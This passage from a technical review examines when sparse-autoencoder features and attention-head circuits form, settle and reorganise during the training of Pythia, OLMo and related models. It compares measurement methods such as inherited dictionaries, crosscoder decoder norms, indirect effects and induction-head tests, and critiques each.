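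The amount of SAE training matters too. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), the share of features with a near-identical direction (a cosine above 0.9) in an SAE trained from another seed rose with training, but only to 19.8 per cent after about 200 million activations. Stecher and colleagues trained each SAE on 4,000 batches of 64, or roughly 256,000 activations. They match features by function with a looser threshold, so the percentages don't transfer, but this is very little training. Repeating the work with other seeds changed their count of long-lasting features by at most 12 per cent. This suggests that the size of the group is fairly stable, but it is weak evidence that the same features are in it. A better control would match two SAEs from the same checkpoint and use the births and deaths between them as the baseline.

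Sometimes an SAE's dictionary fails to describe a layer's activations. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, the number of live features fell from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000, while the model kept getting better at predicting text. The layer's activations had collapsed into a space of few dimensions that the SAE couldn't describe properly. By the end of training, replacing the layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction hurt the model's predictions more than replacing it with the layer's average output. Training the SAE ten times longer barely changed the number of live features, so the change in the activations was real, but it doesn't mean the model forgot more than 500 concepts.

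### Inheriting the previous dictionary

Xu and colleagues avoid matching features between SAEs by starting each SAE from the weights of the previous one. They train an SAE on the first checkpoint in the usual way, then continue training a copy of it on activations from the next checkpoint. Each feature keeps its index, so researchers can follow what feature 512, for example, responds to at each checkpoint. Later SAEs also need less training data. In one run on Pythia-410M, the first SAE needed 300 million tokens, while later ones needed 5 or 15 million each.

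The justification is that activations change little from one training step to the next. If the gradient is never longer than $G$, and a change in the weights moves the activations by at most $L$ times its size, then with learning rate $\eta$

$$\|x_t - x_{t-1}\| \le \eta L G .$$

This bound applies to a single training step. Most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, which makes the bound 1,000 times looser, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real checkpoints don't meet the ideal condition. A feature can therefore keep its number while its meaning changes. They call this shifting, and it includes features that first activate on one word and later on another. They present the method as a tool for studying how features change, and say that strict tracking from the earliest checkpoints isn't feasible.

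Shared starting weights alone also produce some agreement between SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, two SAEs with the same initial weights but a different data order matched on 30.0 per cent of features at the end of training, down from earlier in training, compared with 19.8 per cent for SAEs with different seeds. Paulo and Belrose suspect the same effect in earlier work that matched features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2, because all the SAEs in the collection it used started from one seed.

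Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, object that an inherited dictionary is poorly suited to detecting new features. Training has already adapted the dictionary to the old features, so a new one has to take over an existing place and may appear late or as a change in another feature. Xu and colleagues tested for a related bias by running the procedure backwards, from the final checkpoint to the first, and found much the same overall curves of feature formation. This is good evidence that the general trend doesn't depend on the direction, but it doesn't show whether an individual feature would get the same date both ways.

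Their measure of formation relies less on inheritance than the numbering does. For feature $i$ they take the 25 passages that activate it most at the end of training, and ask how similar the model's activations on those passages already were at step $t$:

$$M_i(t) = \text{average similarity among the 25} - \text{average similarity among random passages}.$$

This method needs an SAE only at the final checkpoint, since the passages stay fixed and the comparison uses the model's own activations. It can still mislead. Early in training, one small GPT-2 model produced nearly identical activations for all text, so the two averages were almost equal and every feature seemed to vanish for a while.

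### One crosscoder for every checkpoint

A crosscoder is fitted to all the checkpoints together. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, chose pairs and triplets of checkpoints on either side of large changes in the model. Let $a^\theta(x)$ be the activation at checkpoint $\theta$ on token $x$. The encoder adds up evidence from every checkpoint to produce one shared list of feature strengths:

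$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_\theta W^\theta_{\text{enc}}\, a^\theta(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big).$$

The function $\sigma$ sets weak values to zero. Each checkpoint then has its own decoder, which turns the shared strengths back into that checkpoint's activation:

$$\hat a^\theta(x) = W^\theta_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b^\theta_{\text{dec}}.$$

Write $d_i^\theta$ for the column of $W^\theta_{\text{dec}}$ that belongs to feature $i$. Training minimises

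$$\sum_\theta \|a^\theta(x)-\hat a^\theta(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_\theta\sum_i \Omega\big(f_i(x)\,\|d_i^\theta\|\big),$$

where $\Omega$ is an increasing function, in the simplest case just its argument. The length $\|d_i^\theta\|$ is the decoder norm. The penalty charges for it separately at each checkpoint, so a feature pays to be present at a checkpoint only if it improves the reconstruction there.

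Take a single feature for plural nouns and three checkpoints: step 0, step 1,000 and step 143,000. Suppose a plural noun adds a vector of length 0, 0.5 and 2 to the activations at the three checkpoints, and other tokens add nothing. Fix the shared strength at 1 on plural nouns, set $\lambda = 0.2$ and let $\Omega$ be its argument. For a true length $s$ and a decoder vector of norm $n$ in the right direction, the cost per plural noun is

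$$(s-n)^2 + 0.2\,n,$$

which is lowest at $n = s - 0.1$, or at zero if $s$ is below 0.1. The norms come out as 0, 0.4 and 1.9. At step 0, a norm of 0.5 would add 0.25 to the reconstruction error and 0.1 to the penalty and gain nothing. Reconstruction alone would favour zero there as well. The penalty makes the difference for faint traces, such as a chance correlation of length 0.05, which it removes completely.

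The shared strength equals 1 on plural nouns even though the step-0 model has learned nothing about them, because the encoder can get the information from the final checkpoint. Only the decoder norm shows when the feature emerged. The norm's absolute size is arbitrary, since doubling the strength and halving all three norms leaves the loss unchanged, so we divide each norm by the largest to get 0, 0.21 and 1. Ge and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.3 when counting how long features last. With the same cut-off on these rescaled norms, the feature would count as absent at step 1,000, when it already has a quarter of its final strength. Their version needs some cut-off because a detail of its activation function leaves absent features with small positive norms.

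To check that decoder norm measures something real, Ge and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from one checkpoint's activations whether a given crosscoder feature is active. A probe's error should be low if the feature is easy to read from that checkpoint. The correlation between probe error and decoder norm averaged -0.867 over features, with a standard deviation of 0.153. Decoder norm is therefore a good guide to how easily a linear classifier can separate the tokens where a feature is active from the rest, although the spread means that it works much less well for some features. Probe error doesn't measure whether the model uses the information.

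Bayazit and colleagues address use directly. The usual comparison of two checkpoints takes the second norm as a share of both, $\|d_i^2\|/(\|d_i^1\|+\|d_i^2\|)$. They replace each norm with the feature's indirect effect, an estimate of how far setting the feature to zero would shift the model from the right answer towards a wrong one:

$$\text{RelIE}_i = \frac{|\text{IE}_i^2|}{|\text{IE}_i^1| + |\text{IE}_i^2|}.$$

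A feature with a steady norm that starts to help with verb agreement only at the second checkpoint would score near 0.5 on the norms and near 1 on this measure. The formula ignores the sign of each effect, so a feature that first hurt and later helped by the same amount scores 0.5, as if its effect had not changed. It therefore helps to check the underlying effects too.

A feature's decoder norm also depends on what else is in the activations. Ge and colleagues rescale all checkpoints to the same average activation size before fitting. In a GPT-2 model, the signal for a token's position was so large at the start of training that this rescaling shrank the norms of the other early features. As a result, those features seemed to peak later than in Pythia.

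A crosscoder gives a feature the same firing pattern at every checkpoint but lets its direction vary. Ge and colleagues could therefore measure how far features turn, and found that most features' directions before step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular to their directions afterward. Du and colleagues use a simpler shared dictionary, a single ordinary SAE trained on pooled activations and then frozen, so that each feature number always refers to the same direction. This suits the reinforcement learning they study, because activations change little during it. In early pretraining, however, the frozen SAE could show one feature disappearing and another appearing when a single feature had changed direction.

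The shared firing pattern can also cause two different features to be treated as one. Suppose the final model marks all plural nouns, while the model at step 1,000 marks only those ending in "-s", with a vector of length 1. Suppose also that half of all plural nouns end in "-s". Ignoring the penalty, the decoder vector that best fits the early checkpoint is the average over all plural nouns, which has length 0.5. A weaker feature that covered all plural nouns with a vector of length 0.5 would give the same norm. Ge and colleagues argue that training discourages such mismatches because they add reconstruction error, and that the features' consistent meanings suggest mismatches are uncommon. This is persuasive for unrelated features, but less so when the early feature is a narrower version of the later one. Bayazit and colleagues warn that it is easy to mistake a changing feature for a stable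 concept.

A larger dictionary can reduce that error by giving the early version its own feature, but it may then split one concept into several features across training. In their largest crosscoder, Ge and colleagues found three features that all respond to long passages of repeated text, each present for a different stretch of training. Smaller dictionaries covered the same concept with fewer features. The individual norms show features appearing and disappearing abruptly, yet almost exactly one feature for repeated text was present at each checkpoint after step 2,000.

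## When features form, settle and change in Pythia and OLMo

Some features in a trained model exist before training begins. Ge and colleagues found two groups of features in a middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B. Initialisation features are present in the random network at step 0, dip and recover around step 128, and then slowly fade. Emergent features begin to grow around step 1,000 and reach full strength at very different times, some gradually and some abruptly. Only emergent features can support the argument that a model learned a behaviour, so it matters how certain their starting step is and what happens to them afterwards.

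### Around step 1,000

Emergent features still began to rise near step 1,000 when Ge and colleagues repeated the analysis on two Pythia-160M runs with other seeds, on a GPT-2 model trained at Stanford, with half as many checkpoints, and with different text for fitting the crosscoder. The extra Pythia runs share the original's architecture, corpus and training schedule, so they mainly show that the timing doesn't depend on one set of random weights. The GPT-2 run is more informative because its corpus was different too.

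Other measurements also show large changes at about this time. *Learning to Read Out* finds that the readout, the final matrix that turns a model's last hidden state into scores for each possible next token, reorganises between steps 512 and 1,600 in three sizes of Pythia. Grammar improves in the same period. Bayazit and colleagues tested Pythia-1B on subject-verb agreement with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs that differ in a single grammatical point. Accuracy rose from about 50 per cent, which is chance, after 128 million tokens (about step 64) to above 90 per cent after 4 billion (about step 2,000). A smaller bend in the curve near step 512 suggests that the model learned agreement with irregular plurals such as "octopi" before it could handle a distracting clause between subject and verb.

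In Pythia-160M, a feature's direction before step 1,000 is nearly perpendicular to its direction afterwards. This is weaker evidence of a change than it looks, because two random directions in the model's 768-dimensional activation space are also nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of only about 0.04. An emergent feature has a decoder norm near zero before step 1,000, so its direction there may be little more than noise. The result fits features that didn't exist yet at least as well as features that existed and then turned. The rotation after step 1,000 is easier to interpret, because it was slow enough that the final directions still clearly resembled those from early in this period.

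Most emergent features in Pythia-160M were present at more than 60 per cent of the 32 checkpoints Ge and colleagues used, which means at least 20. Eleven of the checkpoints come before step 1,000, so a feature that formed at step 1,000 and never disappeared would be present at 21. Most emergent features must therefore have formed by about step 2,000 and lasted to the end, or very nearly. Some features do form late, but they are a minority by this measure.

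### Word statistics before features

The training loss falls fastest at the very beginning, when emergent features haven't started to grow. Ge and colleagues think that the model is learning simple word statistics in this period. Unigram statistics are how often each token occurs, and bigram statistics are how often each token follows another. To measure how well the model had learned them, they computed the KL divergence between the model's predictions $P$ and the frequencies $Q$ in a sample of 10 million tokens,

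$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

which is zero when the two match exactly. Both the unigram and the bigram version dropped to low values early in training. Over the same period, the training loss approached the lowest value that a model could reach if it knew only these frequencies.

Subject-verb agreement shows why such a model has to learn more. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that knows only which words tend to follow "cabinet" will prefer "is" to "are", because "cabinet" is singular. To predict "are", the model has to carry information about "keys" past "cabinet", and a feature for plural subjects could do that.

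Their second piece of evidence concerns how features share the activation space. For a feature with decoder vector $d_i$ at some checkpoint, and with $\hat d_i$ the same vector scaled to length one, they compute a dimensionality

$$D_i = \frac{\|d_i\|^2}{\sum_j (\hat d_i\cdot d_j)^2}.$$

Two perpendicular features of equal length each get a value of 1, for a total of 2. If they point the same way, each gets 0.5, for a total of 1. A high total means the features use the available space with little overlap. In both models, the total fell and then rose around the turning point, and in the largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M it reached about 70 per cent of the 768 dimensions. Ge and colleagues conclude that the initialisation features are compressed to make room for the emergent ones. They call the periods before and after the turning point the statistical learning phase and the feature learning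 phase.

The names exaggerate the contrast somewhat. A model that predicts from the previous token must represent that token somehow, and many initialisation features respond to single tokens. The growth of *new* features comes second. The account also rests on few models. OLMo and BLOOM, a multilingual open model, have no checkpoints early enough to show the transition. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) studies the order in which simple skills emerge in more families, including OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and the LLM360 models, but it samples about 20 checkpoints from the first trillion tokens of each. That is far too few to resolve a change that Pythia completes within a few billion tokens.

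It is easy to tell where a model's behaviour in the first phase comes from. Nothing in a transformer's design specifies that "of" is more common than "octopus", so a model that reproduces the word frequencies of its corpus learned them from the corpus. The architecture could still have much more influence on the features of the second phase.

### From single words to classes of words

Simple features form before complex ones, on average. Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen emergent features from 1, for a single word, to 5, for a theme that unites varied contexts. The ratings correlated with the step at which each feature peaked ($r = 0.309$, $p = 0.002$). This correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but it accounts for only about 10 per cent of the variation, so a feature's complexity is a poor guide to when it will peak.

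The order is clearer for types of feature with an exact definition. The researchers searched Pythia-6.9B for previous-token features, which respond to whatever follows a particular word, and most of those they found arose between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which respond when a phrase is about to repeat, and features that are active throughout one specific kind of passage mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. It makes sense that induction features came after previous-token features, because an induction head relies on the tags that an earlier head adds.

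Xu and colleagues describe a similar progression in three sizes of Pythia and in GPT-2. Features for single tokens are present from the first checkpoint, while features for concepts form gradually, such as one that responds to both "authentication" and the code fragment "getRole()". They sampled 256 features and sorted their histories into three patterns: some keep responding to the same token throughout, some shift from one meaning to another, and some start as noise and come to respond to a token or concept. One feature responded at first to the word "firm" in every sense, including "a firm mattress" and "the US firm", but by the end the examples that activated it most strongly were all about companies. This illustrates how an early feature can seem to have a settled meaning and still change what it represents. The researchers assigned these meanings by reading examples, so the categories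 depend on their judgement.

It is harder to date when features for academic subjects form. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, passed exam questions through 25 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and recorded which labelled features became active. Fewer than 3 per cent became active in the first 1,000 steps. The share of active features rose by 19.4 percentage points at step 5,000, fell by 31.8 points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, rose by 55.9 points over the next 10,000 steps, and ended above 99 per cent. Features for physics, mathematics and law showed some activity from the start, whereas those for history, biology and chemistry showed none until about step 10,000.

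These dates probably reflect the method as much as the model. Sawmya and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoder only on the final checkpoint, so the autoencoder would miss chemistry if an earlier checkpoint represented it along a different direction. A temporary shift in the activations could easily have caused the dip, whereas a model is unlikely to lose a third of its subjects and recover them within 20,000 steps. The subject curves also overlap, because one feature labelled "Natural Phenomena and Processes" counts towards biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics.

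### Following one agreement feature

Bayazit and colleagues used their relative indirect effect to follow what each feature does for subject-verb agreement. Each test item is a prompt with one right and one wrong next token, such as "The octopi" followed by "have" or "has". They score the model by

$$m = \log p(\text{wrong}) - \log p(\text{right}),$$

which is lower when the model does better. A feature's indirect effect is the amount by which $m$ rises when they set the feature to zero, so it is positive if the feature was helping. With three checkpoints instead of two, the relative indirect effect becomes a list of three shares, each the absolute size of the effect at one checkpoint divided by the total for all three.

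Feature 10523 in the crosscoder for Pythia-1B responds to plural nouns for people, such as "students" and "bloggers". Its share of the total indirect effect across three checkpoints is 0.02 after 1 billion tokens, 0.68 after 4 billion and 0.30 at the end of training. As an invented example, suppose that at 4 billion tokens the model continues "The students" with "are" at a probability of 0.60 and "is" at 0.20, and that zeroing the feature changes these to 0.50 and 0.25. Then $m$ rises from $\ln(0.20/0.60) = -1.10$ to $\ln(0.25/0.50) = -0.69$, an indirect effect of 0.41. If the effects at 1 billion tokens and at the end of training were 0.01 and 0.18, the total would be 0.60, which gives the shares above.

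The feature therefore did almost nothing for agreement at about step 512, helped most at step 2,000, and still helped at the end. Two narrower features had their largest shares at the first checkpoint. One, for nouns ending in "-ists", such as "capitalists", has shares of 0.45, 0.41 and 0.14, and the other, for the singular noun "woman", has 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34. The model seems to have handled agreement word by word at first and later relied on a general feature for groups of people. The shares alone can't establish this, because they compare each feature only with itself at other times. A feature's share can fall while the feature remains one of the most important in the model.

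The indirect effects are estimates based on gradients, so the researchers checked them by removing the ten most important features for each type of agreement, one at a time, and comparing each feature's real effect at two checkpoints. The rank correlation between the ratio of those effects and the relative indirect effect averaged 0.945 for Pythia and 0.952 for OLMo. With decoder norms in place of indirect effects, it averaged 0.787 and 0.843. Norms are thus a reasonable guide to when a model uses a feature, at least among features that matter for the task, but they are noticeably worse than indirect effects.

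### Change after accuracy levels off

Pythia-1B's agreement accuracy hardly changes after 4 billion tokens, but the features behind it change. Bayazit and colleagues list 24 features that ranked in the top ten at at least one of three checkpoints, and class 16 as specific to a single checkpoint. Those specific to the end of training include detectors for prepositions, first names and nouns made from verbs, such as "reactions". The top 100 features were more stable, and many were shared between 4 billion tokens and the end of training.

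OLMo-1B trained for much longer. Its accuracy mostly levelled off at 33 billion tokens, but its activations were still changing at 3 trillion. One feature, for plural nouns that describe people by their jobs or attributes, had half its effect at each of those two checkpoints. Other features seem to appear and then disappear completely. A detector for regular plural nouns had all its effect at 4 billion tokens, and a different feature with nearly the same description had all its effect at 33 billion.

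Those two detectors may really be one concept that the crosscoder split, so a list of top features can make turnover look higher than it was. The lists are also less complete for later checkpoints, because the crosscoder misses more of what the model uses. When the researchers replaced Pythia's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction, the prediction loss rose by 0.03 nats at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at the end of training.

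The evidence from BLOOM is harder to attribute to splitting. Early in training, many of the model's grammatical features responded to only one language, including one that detected the main verb in English sentences. By the end, the most important features for agreement in English, French, Spanish and Portuguese overlapped much more than they had at 55 billion tokens, even though accuracy was similar at both points. Splitting would tend to spread a concept over more features, but here several languages came to share the same ones. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer, and most of the features Hindi shared with the other languages were for punctuation and brackets.

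Ge and colleagues found that the features Pythia-160M used for a single construction changed during training. For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", the model first developed features for plural nouns and later ones that mark the phrase "near the desk" or its end. Three of these later features were each the largest contributor at different points in training. At every checkpoint, removing a few tens of features ruined performance, and keeping only those features largely preserved it. On a harder task, in which the model must work out which of two people receives an object, removing the top features damaged performance, but keeping only those features wasn't enough to preserve it.

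### Features that form early and last

Stecher and colleagues asked whether features that form early and persist matter more than the rest. They count a feature as persistent if it stays matched across at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. They found 51 persistent features in Pythia-160M, 73 per cent of which were present by step 1,000, and 49 in Pythia-410M, 59 per cent of which were present by then. Pythia-160M's prediction loss was still above 5 nats at that step, compared with about 2.9 at the end of training. About a third of the persistent features were weakly active even at step 0.

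The definition favours early features. The six checkpoints are at steps 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000, so anything that first appears after step 40,000 can't qualify. When the rule requires all six checkpoints, 100 per cent of the features are present at step 1,000 by definition, although the paper presents this as a sign of robustness. The figures of 73 and 59 per cent are more meaningful, because a feature could also have qualified by starting at step 10,000 or 40,000.

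It is hard to tell at step 1,000 which features will last. A simple statistical model, given six properties of each feature's activity at that step, ranked a feature that would persist above one that would not about 80 per cent of the time. The most useful property was how broadly the feature was active. But only 4 of the 37 features the model rated most likely to persist in Pythia-160M did so, which is about nine times better than chance.

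To test how important the features were, the researchers removed whole groups of them from four layers at once. One comparison group had less persistent features which, like the persistent ones, were active on sets of tokens that contained the sets for many other features. Another group had features that were active about as often, but whose sets contained no other feature's set. The table gives the increase in prediction loss in nats, with 95 per cent intervals.

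| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Not persistent, many others nested inside | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| None nested inside | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In the smaller model, the intervals for the first two groups overlap considerably, so the evidence that persistence itself matters comes mainly from the larger model. Removing features one at a time showed no difference between broad and narrow features.

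An appendix reports that 32 of the 51 persistent features in Pythia-160M have readable meanings, such as word endings, causal nouns, or sentence openers like "Although" and "However". Removing all 32 raised the loss by 0.001 nats, which is indistinguishable from zero. Removing the other 19, which were hard to interpret with an automatic labeller, raised it by 0.91 nats, with a very wide interval of 0.06 to 2.55. Many of those 19 are active on stray bytes of unusual characters, fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text, or HTML separators.

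Stecher and colleagues argue that their result isn't explained by how the model splits text into tokens, but that is difficult to reconcile with these numbers, at least for the claim about importance. The model may have other ways to do what the readable features do, in which case removing only those features would hide their contribution. As it stands, the experiment shows that Pythia-160M depends on some early, lasting features for handling awkward bytes, but it doesn't support the idea that the rest of the model depends on early features for grammar or discourse.

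### Telling formation, settling and reorganisation apart

In these studies, a feature *forms* when a measure of its presence, either its decoder norm or the similarity of the model's activations on the feature's typical passages, rises from near zero. If the model already does the task, the feature's indirect effect should also rise. Feature 10523 is a fairly clear example, because its share of the effect rose from almost nothing to its peak between steps 512 and 2,000.

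A feature *settles* when further training stops changing it, but its properties settle at different times. The text that a feature responds to usually settles well before its direction. How much the model relies on the feature may settle later still, or never. For example, feature 10523 kept responding to plural nouns for people while its contribution to agreement changed. Describing a feature as "stable from step 20,000" is therefore incomplete without specifying which property was stable.

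*Reorganisation* shows up as internal change with little or no change in performance. The most dramatic example is the collapse of Pythia-160M's last layer. Between step 80,000 and the end of training, the effective number of dimensions its activations occupied fell from 84 to 13, and the largest activation fell from 108 to 15, while the prediction loss kept improving. In a milder example, BLOOM's languages came to share features.

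Because features reorganise during training, an ablation at step 2,000 could show that agreement depends on feature 10523, but by step 143,000 agreement might depend largely on other features. The argument about origins therefore relies on the ablation in the last base checkpoint.

None of these dates applies to sycophancy. The features that these studies tracked mostly concern particular tokens, grammar, punctuation and subject matter, and the tasks have a single correct next word. Ge and colleagues attribute this partly to the limited abilities of Pythia models. To defer to a user, a model must track who claimed what and how firmly, which is much more complex than marking a noun as plural. Of the features for grammatical agreement, the closest to a social one detects words like "students" and "bloggers". Features that depend on a wide context tended to form late in Pythia-6.9B, but the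 link between complexity and timing is weak, so this is only weak evidence that features for social behaviour would also form late.

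## When circuits form and whether they keep the same parts

Attention heads are easier to follow through training than features. Head 6 of layer 4 is in the same place at every checkpoint, while researchers have to match features across separate sparse autoencoders. But a head's weights change during training, and its function can change with them. A circuit can therefore keep working while the heads that make it up change, in which case it isn't obvious what its formation date refers to.

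### The induction circuit

The induction circuit, a pair of attention heads that completes repeated phrases, has the best-documented history. In the sequence A B C A B, where each letter stands for any token, a previous-token head marks C as "preceded by B". At the second B, the induction head uses that mark to find C and predict it as the next token.

The rule works for any tokens, even random ones. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore test for induction heads on repeated random sequences. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one and its output makes that token more likely.

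The circuit normally needs two layers. A head's attention is determined by comparing a query, a vector computed from the current token, with a key, a vector computed from each earlier token. In the first layer, C's key contains nothing about the B before it, so a query from the second B can't be used to find C. A head in one layer has to add that information before a head in a later layer can use it.

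Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers during training. They measured in-context learning as the drop in average loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, which shows how much a model gains from extra context. The drop was less than 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion training tokens, reached roughly 0.4 by 5 billion, and then stayed there, with nearly the same value in models of very different sizes. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a small bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

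The predictions changed as one would expect if the models had begun to copy. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a model became better during the window at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

In small attention-only models, removing induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues did not run this test on their largest models, so the evidence for those models is mainly correlational. They also caution that the mechanism could change later in training even while the in-context learning score stays constant.

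### Changing the architecture to move the date

To go beyond correlation, the researchers changed how attention heads form their keys. In their "smeared key" models, each key is a mixture of the current token's key and the previous token's:

$$k_j \;\leftarrow\; \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}.$$

Here $\sigma$ converts $\alpha$ into a number between 0 and 1, and training sets a separate $\alpha$ for each head. If $\sigma(\alpha)$ is 0.1, for example, C's key consists mostly of B's key, so a query that matches B's key makes the head attend directly to C. A single layer can then do what the whole circuit does.

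One-layer models with smeared keys acquired the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models never develop, and models with two or more layers acquired it earlier than usual. If induction were only one of several important mechanisms, one might have expected only part of the improvement to come earlier. But smeared keys make any computation on pairs of neighbouring tokens easier, including computations unrelated to copying, which makes the experiment less decisive. Olsson and colleagues advise against strong conclusions about large models.

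The architecture therefore determines whether this circuit can form and affects when it does. An ordinary one-layer transformer can't form it on any dataset. Smeared keys make it possible, but copying isn't built into the design, and training still has to find suitable values for $\alpha$ and the head's other weights. The circuit is therefore learned, but changing when it forms through the architecture alone reveals little about which data it needs. Finding that out requires experiments on the data, such as varying how often sequences repeat.

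Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a two-layer model simple enough to prove results about. The model receives a list of items, each followed by its label, then sees one of the items again and must output that item's label. If all weights start at zero and each training step averages over all possible data, 19 numbers describe the weights throughout training, however large the model is. In experiments, three of these numbers grew large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the final item attend to the correct label, and the third makes the model output that label. When the researchers trained only these three, the circuit emerged in much the same way and slightly faster.

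They also proved that the three always emerge in a fixed order, and that the total time grows with the square of the context length. The proof assumes that the circuit is absent at step 0. The task and architecture then determine its whole development, so in this model a circuit can be both learned and bound to form.

In real pretraining, the point at which induction heads form also depends on batch size and context length. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that they form after fewer tokens when the batches or contexts are smaller. Larger batches or contexts reduce the number of training steps needed, however, which seems to contradict the proof about long contexts. A likely reason is that the toy model learns only from its prediction at the end of the list, so a longer list adds distractions without adding anything to learn from, whereas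 a language model learns from every token. Because the timing varies with these settings, the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens found in one group of models can't serve as a standard for others.

### The same algorithm with different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked circuits for four tasks across the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The tasks were subject-verb agreement, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, and indirect object identification. In the last task, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary".

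At each checkpoint, the researchers estimated how much corrupting each connection between heads and other components would reduce the model's performance. They then looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80 per cent of that performance. They also scored heads on how well they did particular jobs, such as copying a name.

The timing was similar across model sizes. In most models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, and the ability to pick a later year followed immediately. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name, emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens, just before or while the models improved on the naming task. Beyond a certain size, larger models didn't learn the tasks faster. On the naming task, the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models learned at about the same rate as Pythia-160M.

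This is good evidence that model size has little effect on when circuits form, at least for these easy tasks. It doesn't show that they would form at the same point in other training runs, since all the Pythia models have the same batch size and process the same text in the same order.

Individual heads kept the same function less reliably. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 began acting as a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Another head, which continued sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday", lost this function near the end of training just as a head in the last layer gained it. Performance stayed about the same.

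To find out whether the algorithm had also changed, Tigges and colleagues first worked out how the finished model solves the naming task. Induction heads and, in the larger models, duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. A second group of heads uses this information to direct the name-movers away from "John" and towards "Mary". Copy suppression heads also lower the score of the repeated name. For each step, the researchers disabled the heads responsible and measured the effect as a share of the effect of disabling everything that could influence the same point. The shares were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the last step. They did not shift dramatically at any tested checkpoint after the circuit had formed, even when individual heads changed function.

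The broad outline of the algorithm therefore seems to stay the same even when the heads that carry it out change. The details could still vary, because a share of 50 per cent means that other heads could contribute substantially by a different route. The result also covers only the period after every type of head had appeared.

### Before the circuit is complete

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found that Pythia models go through an early stage in which they score the wrong name higher than the correct one. At step 2,000, or about 4 billion tokens, Pythia-160M scored the correct name, "Mary", above "John" on only 32 per cent of prompts, where guessing would give 50. Its prediction loss on ordinary text kept falling during this stage. Nine further runs with different seeds or data orders also fell below chance.

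This appears to happen because copying develops before suppression. Some heads already copy the repeated name at step 2,000. Replacing their outputs with an average from prompts without a repeated name raised the score of "Mary" relative to "John". The head that later does most to suppress the repeated name gave less than 1 per cent of its attention to the second "John" at step 2,000, but 85 per cent at step 3,000.

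Dahiya and Blondin then copied only that head's final weights into the step-2,000 model. This reversed the model's average preference and closed 35 per cent of the gap to its final performance. In the 410-million-parameter model, it closed 68 per cent. The early activations must therefore already have carried some of the information the head needed. But most of the gap in Pythia-160M remained, so other parts of the model also had to develop after step 2,000.

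Another test shows that the finished circuit can be a very misleading guide to the early one. Replacing the activations at the second "John" with random numbers improved the preference for "Mary" at step 2,000 but ruined it at the end of training. Related reversals occurred in two GPT-2 models and in OLMo-1B, although the researchers don't claim that those models use the same heads or mechanism. They also don't know why copying comes first. Suppression may only become useful once there is copying to suppress, or the training data may set the order.

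This is consistent with the stability that Tigges and colleagues found later in training. But a researcher who measured only the final circuit's strength at earlier checkpoints would see it rise from nothing and could miss the different arrangement that came before that circuit.

### Three one-billion-parameter models

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Yongzhong Xu, 2026) extended the comparison beyond Pythia. Two of the three models are dense, so every token uses the whole network. The third, OLMoE, is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. Xu tested up to ten checkpoints of each model for heads that gave the correct induction target at least 50 times as much attention as a baseline position. Overlap here is the number of heads in both the earliest and the final circuit, divided by the number in at least one of them.

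| Model | Design | Three or more induction heads by | Half of all heads are attention sinks by | Overlap of earliest and final induction circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Dense | 6 billion tokens | 300 billion | 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | Dense | 23 billion | 264 billion | 0.33 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | Mixture of experts | 20 billion | 419 billion | 0.29 |

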